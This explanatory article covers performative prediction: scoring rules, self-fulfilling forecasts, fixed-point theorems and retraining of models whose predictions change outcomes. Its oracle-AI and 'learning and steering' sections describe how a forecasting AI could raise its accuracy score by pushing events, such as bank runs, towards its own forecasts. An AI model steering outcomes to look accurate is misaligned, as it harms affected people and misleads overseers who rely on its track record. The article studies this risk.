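# Performative prediction and self-fulfilling forecasts in AI track records

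## Forecasts, accuracy records and predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the event it predicts. People read a forecast and act on it, and their actions help cause or prevent the event. This complicates the common practice of judging forecasters, human or AI, by how often they have been right.

Suppose a newspaper publishes forecasts from an AI system that many people trust on the economy, and the system puts the chance of a run on a certain bank at 90%. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so each depositor who reads the forecast has a reason to withdraw before the others do. Within days, the bank closes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works through a similar example, in which the probability of a run depends on the published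 forecast.

When an AI gives a bank a 90% chance of failing and the bank then fails, the forecast may or may not have caused the failure. The system may have detected bad loans that would have sunk the bank within the month anyway. The bank may have been sound and would have traded for decades without the forecast. Or it may have been weak and might have survived if the forecast had not pushed it into failure. A scorekeeper who records only the probability and the outcome makes the same entry in all three cases, and the system's reputation rises by the same amount.

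### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster who says that it "may rain" can never be wrong. Scoring a forecast requires a stated probability, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and an agreed way of settling whether it rained. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, developed the most common measure for such forecasts while trying to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Brier observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather.

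The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 70%:

- rain: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- no rain: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster's record is their average score over many forecasts. Brier's version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and some later authors reverse the sign so that higher is better. Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On the 0-to-1 scale, the forecasts average about 0.1, while a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

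A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events occur, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In a series of 85 forecasts that Brier reports, the Weather Bureau's forecasters were poorly calibrated. It rained on only half of the occasions when they had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

Calibration alone is cheap, however. Where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can achieve it by saying 30% every day. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the standard way of separating this kind of success from real discrimination. Suppose that a forecaster uses only a few fixed probabilities, say 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and sorts every event into one of these bins. Then, with the sign arranged so that lower is better,

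average Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + miscalibration.

Here f is the fraction of forecast events that happened. Resolution measures how far the frequency in each bin is from f, and is high when the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration measures how far each bin's stated probability is from the frequency in that bin. The forecaster who says 30% every day has no miscalibration and no resolution, and so scores f(1 − f) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

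MacKay describes the first term, f(1 − f), as uncertainty that the forecaster cannot alter. That is true of rain but need not be true of bank runs, because forecasts may affect how often they happen and therefore change f. The term shrinks as f approaches 0 or 1.

The same assumption sits underneath the main theoretical argument for the Brier score, which is that it rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the usual definition: a scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score passes. Let b be the forecaster's real belief and p the reported probability. The expected score is

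b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The second term on the right does not contain p. The first is smallest, at zero, when p = b, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Some plausible alternatives do not reward honesty. If the rule used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. With its sign reversed, it is the quantity that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

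The argument works only if b stays fixed while the forecaster chooses p. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that earlier work on scoring rules assumed that predictions do not influence the events they concern. In the bank-run case, b changes with p, so the forecaster can affect the second term.

A prize for the top score, or a bonus for passing a threshold, can also undermine a proper score's incentive for honesty, even where nobody can influence the outcome. MacKay was leading a football prediction tournament with a few matches to go, and switched from honest estimates to more cautious ones to protect the lead. Players in second or third place may instead claim more certainty than they have, hoping to get lucky and move up. Reputation can have the same effect as a prize if the public remembers only the winner.

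### Why a long record earns trust

One good forecast is weak evidence of skill, since a guess can be right. A long record is stronger statistical evidence because good and bad luck tend to cancel over many forecasts, and MacKay explains that skill then accounts for more of the difference between forecasters.

American businesses paid for economic forecasts in the 1920s, but readers "took forecasts on faith", as the historian Walter Friedman puts it in Pacific Standard's *The Goofy Origins and Dismal Track Record of Modern Economic Forecasting*. In 1933 Alfred Cowles published a check of the recommendations that 24 financial publications had made between 1928 and 1932, and found no evidence that the forecasters were accurate. Checking forecasts against outcomes was an improvement on trusting them, and it is still the best protection against forecasters who are confident but have no skill.

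A forecaster's accuracy record is often the only protection people have against bad predictions. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that people most want predictions in complicated situations that they do not understand well. They cannot inspect the forecaster's reasoning in these situations, so they compare past predictions with past outcomes. Machine learning has made this reliance on past accuracy more common, because a model can predict well without showing its users what causes the outcomes.

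A long track record reduces the role of luck in a forecaster's score, but it does not correct for forecasts that influence their own outcomes. If each of a thousand forecasts moves events slightly towards what it predicted, those effects accumulate instead of cancelling out as luck does, and the forecaster looks better than foresight alone would justify. That reputation then attracts more readers, through whom the next forecast can affect events.

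### Sealed and public forecasts

The obvious way to remove the effect is to keep the forecast from anyone who might respond to it. A sealed forecast is recorded for scoring but shown to nobody until the outcome is known. A public forecast reaches people whose actions can affect the outcome. The distinction goes back to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote of "private" and "public" predictions in 1954. They showed, as Herbert Simon did the same year, that some public forecast can still come true under fairly mild conditions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the modern machine-learning work on the subject back to these papers.

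Whether a forecast is "public" in this sense depends on whether its readers can affect the outcome, and has little to do with how many readers there are. Millions of people read the weather forecast, but none of them can change tomorrow's rain, so publishing the forecast doesn't affect its accuracy score. A hospital's estimate that a patient will probably die may reach only one medical team. If the team responds by withdrawing life-saving treatment, an example given in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), its response settles the outcome.

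A public forecast is self-fulfilling if its release makes the predicted event more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The platform therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. A forecast is self-defeating if its release makes the predicted event less likely. For example, when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

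Fybish and Susnjak describe a more serious self-fulfilling prediction, in which a bank's model marks a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the extra cost can cause the default. Their self-defeating example is a model that estimates which patients will soon be back in hospital after discharge. Staff give the high-risk patients extra care, and some of them stay well. An accuracy score counts the default as a correct prediction and the patients who stay well as errors, so a very useful forecaster can have a poor public record while a model that contributes to harm scores better.

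### Morgenstern and Merton

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. He had spent time at Harvard, home of the Harvard Economic Service, which sold business forecasts based on three curves for speculation, business and money. In the book, he rejected the curves partly because he thought an economy was too complex for such regularities. His more basic objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He compared the forecaster's position to that of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who each try to guess what the other will do, and each guess gives the other a reason to do something else. The problem is worse in an economy, which involves far more than two people.

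Morgenstern thought that this difficulty set the social sciences apart. *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard, 2010) summarises his argument that an economist's prediction can change economic events, whereas an astronomer's has no effect on the stars. That much is hard to dispute, but the further claim that readers' reactions must always make a forecast false does not follow, because they may also make it come true.

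*Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) retells a story that the economist James Tobin heard from Professor W. L. Crum of Harvard. Crum said that in the summer of 1929 a statistical assistant at the Harvard Economic Service became alarmed at signs of a sharp downturn in the charts. Crum saw no cause for one in current business conditions and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could itself do damage, so he suppressed the finding. Fair and colleagues find only mild support for the story in the data, and the service had printed warnings of a recession that spring. They add in a footnote that Crum lost the chance of a reputation for "Delphic wisdom" by suppressing the finding. Had the service published the assistant's warning, the October crash would have seemed to vindicate its methods, even if the warning had helped cause the crash.

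The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the example of the fictional Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, Merton notes, do not influence its orbit. Merton also mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that leads to behaviour that makes it false, but does not discuss it further.

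Later writers have dropped the requirement that the belief be false at the start. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls a prediction self-fulfilling if it comes true because of how people used it, even if the event would have happened anyway for some other reason. This wider definition suits probabilities better, since a forecast of 60% is neither true nor false when it appears.

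Merton saw that a self-fulfilling prophecy can protect the forecaster's reputation, because the prophet will cite "the actual course of events" as proof of having been right from the beginning. The people who brought those events about are unlikely to object. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, specifies in his definition that at least some of those involved do not realise that their own belief helped to create the result, so they assume that the belief was true all along. The depositors at the Last National Bank, for example, believe that they got out of a failing bank just in time.

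Merton's bank was hypothetical, so he could stipulate that it was solvent. With a real bank, a researcher would have to establish what would have happened without the rumour, and Biggs stresses how difficult it is to demonstrate a self-fulfilling prophecy in practice.

### Oracle AI

The question has become more pressing with proposals to build powerful oracle AIs, which *Thinking inside the box* defines as AIs that do not act in the world except by answering questions. Their appeal is safety, since a system that only makes predictions seems to leave the decisions to people. Proper scoring rules look like a natural way to train such a system to be honest.

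Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume for the sake of argument that the oracle is perfectly confined, and note that its answers can still affect the world. If it predicts that a share will rise, investors may bid up the price. They think the worst questions to ask are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely simply by giving it as the answer.

When people take advice from many separate forecasters, they hear different things, and some of their reactions cancel out. When one system gives the same forecast to very many people, they are apt to move in the same direction at the same time. Few people are then left who have not seen the forecast and whose behaviour might show what would have happened without it.

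## When a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern believed that any widely accepted economic forecast sets off reactions that make it false. Whether this must happen depends on the response function R(p), which gives the true probability of an event once a forecast of p is public. R is constant for rain, rises with p for a bank run, and may fall as p rises for a traffic jam.

A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct after publication, so that R(p) = p. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the response function R. If Morgenstern was right, the response function of an economic event never has a fixed point.

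### The theorem of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved otherwise, and so did Herbert Simon in the same year. They showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani worked with prices. Simon worked with elections, where voters may join the side that is ahead in the forecasts or rally to the one behind. Both proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which can handle many quantities at once. For a single probability, a few steps are enough:

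1. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the forecast.
2. At p = 0, g equals R(0), which is zero or more because no probability is negative.
3. At p = 1, g equals R(1) − 1, which is zero or less because no probability exceeds 1.
4. If R is continuous, so is g. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between.
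5. At that value of p, R(p) = p.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a pencil drawing. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if it stays inside the square and the pencil is never lifted.

The proof works whether readers' reactions make the event more or less likely. Suppose the chance of a jam on some road is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast, so a higher forecast makes a jam less likely. A forecast of about 53% is still correct, since 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 ≈ 0.533. Forecasts do provoke reactions, as Morgenstern said, but a forecaster can allow for them.

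However, if the event's probability jumps at some forecast value, there may be no forecast that comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a case in which the event is certain if the forecast is below 50% and impossible otherwise. A health ministry could produce this pattern if it always prevented an outbreak when the forecast was 50% or higher and did nothing when it was lower. Every forecast is then wrong, and a forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will alternate between 100% and 0% forever.

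Jumps like this are most likely when one person or institution decides what to do at a fixed threshold. In a large crowd, people have different thresholds, so the total response is smoother. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that economic models with identical, perfectly rational individuals produce sharp jumps that often do not match real behaviour. Only downward jumps can leave no forecast that would come true if published, because R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal unless it jumps down past it.

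### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem shows that a self-consistent forecast exists but gives no practical way of finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the response function R, which requires knowing every equation that governs the market and how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief produces a different R and therefore a different self-consistent forecast.

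Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting lie in making a correct private prediction. That is too optimistic, because a public forecaster must also estimate how readers will react to the forecast. Errors in a public forecast can also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model to farm prices, in which prices can settle down over time if the public forecast is perfect but never reach equilibrium if it is not.

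Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy trading under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. The 1954 theorem therefore shows that public forecasts don't have to fail, but not that a correct one is always available.

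### Reaching a self-consistent forecast by trial and error

If the same kind of event keeps recurring, a forecaster can sometimes reach a self-consistent forecast without knowing R. Suppose that a newspaper publishes the chance that a weekly concert will sell out, and that readers buy tickets sooner when they expect a sell-out. Let the response function be

R(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p,

which is a special case of an example in Perdomo and colleagues. The concert sells out 36% of the time when the newspaper forecasts 0%, and 76% of the time when it forecasts 100%. Setting p = 0.36 + 0.4p gives 0.6p = 0.36, so the only self-consistent forecast is 60%.

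The newspaper does not need the formula. It can publish one forecast for many weeks, count how often the concert sells out, and publish that frequency as its next forecast. Starting from 20%:

- it publishes 0.2 and observes 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44
- it publishes 0.44 and observes 0.536
- it publishes 0.536 and observes 0.574
- it publishes 0.574 and observes 0.590

The distance from 0.6 starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.16, 0.064, 0.026 and 0.010, because each round multiplies it by 0.4, the slope of R. A newspaper that first forecast 100% would approach 60% at the same rate, with 76% and 66.4% as its next two forecasts.

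The self-consistent forecast depends on how strongly readers respond, as Palacio-Vera's objection implies. In this example, a forecast of 50% produces a sell-out 56% of the time. If that stayed the same but readers gave the forecast half as much weight, the response function would be 0.46 + 0.2p and the self-consistent forecast would be 57.5%. A newspaper that gained or lost readers' trust would have to start adjusting its forecasts again.

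Re-forecasting can also fail when a self-consistent forecast exists. If R(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is self-consistent, but a newspaper that starts at 20% observes 80%, publishes 80%, observes 20%, and never gets closer to 50%. Re-forecasting is sure to work if R is a contraction, meaning that any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, below 1, of that change. A contraction has only one self-consistent forecast, because R would leave the distance between two such forecasts unchanged, and a contraction must shrink it.

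### A bank run with three correct forecasts

When readers respond more strongly, several forecasts can be self-consistent for the same event. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a run after a forecast of p is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. A run is less likely than forecast when p is between 10% and 60%, where R(p) is below p, and more likely than forecast when p is between 60% and 90%, where R(p) is above p.

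Suppose the newspaper's AI covers many similar banks in turn and keeps replacing its forecast with the frequency of runs that followed the previous one. If it starts at 50%, its forecasts fall to 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, and continue towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise to 71.8% and 73.8%, and continue towards 90%. It stays at 60% only if it starts at exactly 60%, because an error of one percentage point grows to about 1.2 points in the next round. Repeated forecasting converges to a fixed point if the slope of R there is between −1 and 1, and moves away from it if the slope is steeper.

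| Self-consistent forecast | Slope of R | Effect of re-forecasting nearby | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | moves towards it | 0.09 |
| 60% | 1.225 | moves away from it | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.64 | moves towards it | 0.09 |

The expected Brier score is (p − b)² + b(1 − b), where p is the forecast and b is the true probability. A self-consistent forecast has p = b, so its expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%.

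A 10% chance of a run is far better for depositors than a 90% chance, but both forecasts get the same Brier score, so a forecaster judged on accuracy has no reason to publish one rather than the other. Two newspapers with identical information about the banks could settle at 10% and 90% because one happened to start at 50% and the other at 70%. Both would be calibrated, and both could cite their records as evidence that they understood the banks.

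Palacio-Vera's own model helps explain why bank runs behave like this. It contains "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, who do what they expect most other people to do, and "hermits", such as drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam, who do the opposite. If trackers fully believe a public forecast, it can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible. The forecaster's main obstacle in that case is credibility. Where there are enough hermits, and people revise their expectations after each mistake, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people will believe it.

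Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless use self-consistency as their standard of honesty. If a published forecast could be far from R(p), the event might be much more or less likely than stated, and a reader would learn nothing useful from the forecast. A self-consistent forecast is at least safe to act on. They add that people would also want a very capable oracle AI to choose good fixed points over bad ones, or better still, not to consider how to influence the world at all. Self-consistency guarantees neither of these. Like calibration, it also does not guarantee that a forecast is informative.

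### From one forecast to a predictive model

The 1954 papers were about one central forecast. A bank's credit model makes a separate prediction for every applicant, and its use can change not only their repayments but also the applicants themselves, some of whom may close credit lines to improve their scores. Perdomo and colleagues extended the theory to such models.

They describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. In place of R, they use a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the whole distribution of data that results from deploying the model: how common each kind of applicant becomes and how often each kind defaults. The map depends only on the model now in use, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

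The strength of the feedback is the map's sensitivity, ε. A map is ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × (distance between θ and θ′)

for any two models. W is the "earth mover's distance" between two distributions, the least average distance that one would have to shift the probability in one of them to turn it into the other. With a single yes-or-no event, W is just the difference between two probabilities. If the forecast itself is the parameter, as in the concert example, ε is the slope of the response function, 0.4.

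Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error, or loss, of model θ on the data that another model φ produces. There are two ways to define a good model using this risk.

- A model θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′. No alternative does better on the data that θ itself produced.
- A model θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′. No alternative would do better on the data that the alternative would produce.

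The performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), is the error a model makes after deployment. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for probability forecasts under a proper scoring rule, a performatively stable forecast is self-consistent. In the concert example, a forecast of 60% is stable, but 80% would score slightly better.

A developer can test a model for stability by training the best possible model on the data collected since deployment and checking whether it beats the current one. Testing for optimality requires knowing what would have happened under models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never provide evidence against it. All three self-consistent forecasts in the bank-run example would pass the stability test, including the forecast of a 90% chance of a run.

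### When retraining settles down

Developers commonly retrain a model when its data change, whatever the reason for the change. Perdomo and colleagues analysed what happens if the model itself is the reason. In each round, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and trains the next model to have the lowest possible error on them. This is re-forecasting in a more general form. They proved that it converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

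- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least γ.
- The loss is smooth, which means that its gradient (its slope in the parameters) changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.
- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

The distance from the stable model then shrinks at a steady rate:

distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × distance at the start.

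Suppose the current model is a distance d from the stable one. By the definition of sensitivity, its data differ from the stable model's data by at most εd, which shifts the gradient by at most βεd. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, this shift moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under the third condition. For a forecast with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the factor in the concert example is 0.4, the same rate at which the newspaper's forecasts approached 60%. In the bank-run example, the slope reaches 1.225, so the third condition fails.

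Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is not met. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear in the parameter, so the best model is always at one end of the allowed range. Each new model shifts the data so that the opposite end becomes best, and retraining alternates between the two ends forever, however weak the feedback is.

They also showed that any stable model is close to any optimal one if the feedback is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound can still be large. In the concert example, L is 1 and the bound is 0.4, or 40 percentage points, which is twice the actual gap.

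### Learning and steering

The idea of performative risk makes it possible to separate two ways of becoming more accurate. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the replacement's performative risk as

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the replacement's error under present conditions, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in square brackets is the change in error caused by the replacement's effect on the data, and making it negative is steering.

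In the bank-run example, suppose the newspaper has been publishing 60%, so the chance of a run is 60% and the expected Brier score is 0.24. It then switches to 90%. While the chance of a run is still 60%, the new forecast is worse, with an expected score of (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.33. Once depositors have responded fully, the chance of a run is 90% and the expected score is 0.09. The steering term is 0.09 − 0.33 = −0.24. The newspaper has improved its accuracy by making bank runs more common, without learning anything new about the banks.

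How much a forecaster can gain by steering outcomes depends on its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its users' data through the actions open to it. Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much more accurate the firm could become by steering than by learning alone. A firm with no performative power can improve only by learning. A traffic service with millions of users can steer traffic much more than a new competitor with a few thousand, even if their models are equally good.

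### Learning the response from data

The theory leaves open how a developer would learn the distribution map. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies methods by how much the developer must know about the map. At the lowest level, the developer can only deploy a model and wait for data. A developer with a good simulation can generate as much data as needed without deploying anything. Other methods need a mathematical model of how people respond, or of the entire resulting distribution.

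These differences determine whether the retraining theorem is useful in practice. Drivers may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, but loan applicants can take years to adapt to a new credit model, and each round of retraining has to wait for people to adapt. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining is feasible only where data are easy to obtain, as in a simulation. They know of no real-world dataset that records a full distribution map, since developers see responses only to the models they deploy. Most experiments combine real data with an assumed response. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, took a real credit-scoring dataset and added a rule for how applicants would change their details. Such experiments can check the mathematics, but they cannot show how strongly real people respond.

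The survey also covers versions of the theory in which several models compete, or in which people respond gradually, so the data depend on the past as well as on the current model. A gradual response can slow convergence without changing the final forecast. If only half of the response to each concert forecast arrived by the next round, the newspaper's forecasts would still converge to 60%, but each round would multiply the remaining distance by 0.7 instead of 0.4.

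Past data may not reveal how outcomes respond to predictions at all. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied cases in which a prediction affects only the outcome. Their example formula has the same form as the one in the concert example, with a part that depends on the person's characteristics plus a constant times the prediction. If one fixed model made all the predictions, that constant can't be estimated from records of predictions and outcomes. People with the same characteristics always received the same prediction, so the effect of the prediction can't be separated from the effect of the characteristics.

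Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the two effects can be separated. The model may add some randomness to its predictions, so that similar people receive different ones. It may give only a few distinct answers, such as "high risk" and "low risk", so that a slight difference between people can change the prediction abruptly. Or its predictions may vary in a much more complicated way than the outcomes would if there were no predictions. All three require a record of the predictions as well as the outcomes.

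Even with the right data, a developer has only a limited sample in each round. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how the resulting errors build up. A chance error in one round produces a slightly wrong model, which changes the data for the next round. With a single parameter, their formula is

new variance = (slope)² × old variance + sampling variance,

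where the slope measures how much a change in one model alters the next. In the concert example, the slope is 0.4 and the variance settles at about 1.2 times the sampling variance alone. At the bank-run example's 90% forecast, where the slope is 0.64, it settles at about 1.7 times.

Gao and colleagues tested their method over 10,000 repeated runs, counting how often its 95% confidence intervals (or confidence regions, when there were several parameters) contained the true stable point. They used a simulated lending market with weak and strong feedback, a simulation based on data about support for school students, and a small language model with a fast and a slow mode. In the language model test, a "router" chose the mode for each of five attempts at a question, and the mode that gave the best answer became the router's next training example.

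| Setting | Single fit | Retraining, ignoring inherited errors | Retraining, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| School support | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model router | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The single fit did badly because it estimates the next model in the sequence, which can be far from the stable one. Its intervals contained that next model about 95% of the time in every setting, so a developer who checked only the latest round would have found nothing wrong. Allowing for inherited errors made a clear difference only in the lending market with strong feedback.

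## What a record of accurate public forecasts shows

If an event's chance always equals the published forecast, so that R(p) = p for every p, then every possible forecast is self-consistent and every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who knows nothing about the world can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by always publishing 100%, because the event will then happen every time. An equally ignorant forecaster who always publishes 50% will see the event happen half the time and have an expected score of 0.25.

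Forecasts influence few real events this strongly, but the example shows why it is hard to draw conclusions from a track record. The record contains only forecasts and outcomes, so a reader can work out how often events happened after public forecasts of 70%, but not how often the same events would have happened if nobody had seen those forecasts. Statisticians call this an identification problem because two explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

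Suppose a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and a 30% chance on another 100, and it rains on 70 and 30 of them respectively. A stock tipster tosses a coin for each of 200 shares to decide whether to forecast a 70% or a 30% chance that it will rise. Every share would otherwise have had an even chance, but the tipster's followers buy and sell until the forecasts are right. If the coin lands heads 100 times, the tipster's record can match the weather service's exactly. Both records are calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21 and the same resolution. Yet only the weather service detected a difference that already existed, because the tipster's forecasts created the difference between the two groups of shares.

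Weaker influence can hide part of a forecaster's error. Let q be the chance of an event if the forecast is sealed, and suppose that publication pulls the true chance some fraction w of the way towards the forecast:

R(p) = (1 − w)q + wp, so R(p) − p = (1 − w)(q − p).

If publishing a forecast moves the outcome 75% of the way toward the forecast (w = 0.75), a forecast that would have been wrong by 20 percentage points if kept secret is wrong by only 5.

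Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that a longer record from the same fixed model may not help separate foresight from influence. The direct remedy is to withhold some forecasts at random. Otherwise, a reader has to judge how much influence the forecaster could plausibly have had. Van Basshuysen points out in *Performative Power in Science* that a forecast of a bank failure has little power to change the outcome if few people hear of it and few of those believe it. The same hit rate is therefore better evidence of foresight from an unknown forecaster than from a famous one. If a forecaster became famous by being right, the early forecasts are more informative than the later ones.

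### Passing every calibration test

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that even very strict calibration tests can fail to expose a forecaster who knows nothing.

Perdomo studies "outcome performativity", in which a prediction can change a person's outcome but not the characteristics it was based on. A forecast of heart disease may lead to treatment, for example, but it cannot change how long the patient has smoked. Each case has characteristics x, a published prediction p and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The probability of the event can be any function of x and p.

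Ordinary calibration can hide large errors, because a model may overstate the risk for smokers and understate it for everyone else. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to match the outcomes in many groups at once. Each test is a function c(x, p) that gives more weight to some cases than to others. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated, to within a small error ε, if

|average of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ ε

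for every test in a chosen collection, where the outcomes are those that follow publication. If c is always 1, the test checks only that the average forecast equals the average outcome, which is how Perdomo reads the guarantee in the 1954 papers. If c is 1 for smokers who received a forecast of 30% and 0 for everyone else, it checks whether about 30% of those smokers fell ill. If the collection contains every bounded function, each forecast must equal the true chance of the event for people with those characteristics.

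Equivalently, for yes-or-no events, a predictor is multicalibrated if no test in the matching collection can distinguish the real outcomes from simulated ones. Each simulated outcome is the toss of a coin weighted by the forecast. Perdomo remarks that anyone looking at such data might think the predictor had no influence and was simply very good.

Such a predictor always exists, and a forecaster can find one without knowing how people respond. The proof turns the problem into one that looks harder:

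1. In each round of a game, a forecaster commits to a rule that turns characteristics into a forecast. An opponent who knows the rule then chooses the next case and its outcome, and may choose them to make the forecast look as bad as possible.
2. Algorithms for "online calibration" keep the running total of c(x, p)(y − p) small compared with the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.
3. People who react to forecasts cannot be worse than this opponent, so the same algorithms work on them.
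4. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n rules, and for each new case picks one of them at random and publishes its forecast.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is then at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where Regret(n) is the algorithm's limit on the running total and |C| is the number of tests. For the algorithms Perdomo uses, this limit grows with the square root of n, so four times as much data halves the error. That is the same rate as for predictions that influence nothing.

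Unlike the theorem of 1954, this one does not require a continuous response function. The reason can be seen in one of the algorithms, K29. Before each forecast it calculates S(p), a weighted sum of its past errors y − p, with more weight on cases and forecasts similar to the present one. If S is zero or positive at p = 1, it forecasts 100%. If S is zero or negative at p = 0, it forecasts 0%. Otherwise S changes sign between 0 and 1, and the algorithm forecasts the value of p at which S(p) = 0. In each case, the next error cannot reinforce the accumulated ones, whatever the outcome. The search for a zero works only if S is continuous, which the designer can ensure by choosing suitable weights. The calculation does not use the response function R.

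The random choice in the last step also matters. If the health ministry prevents an outbreak only when the forecast is 50% or higher, a forecaster who switches at random between 49.9% and 50% will on average see outbreaks half the time, which nearly matches the forecasts. The forecaster will therefore pass a test that treats the two forecasts as nearly equal. But an outbreak follows every forecast of 49.9% and no forecast of 50%, so a reader who noticed the difference could predict every outbreak.

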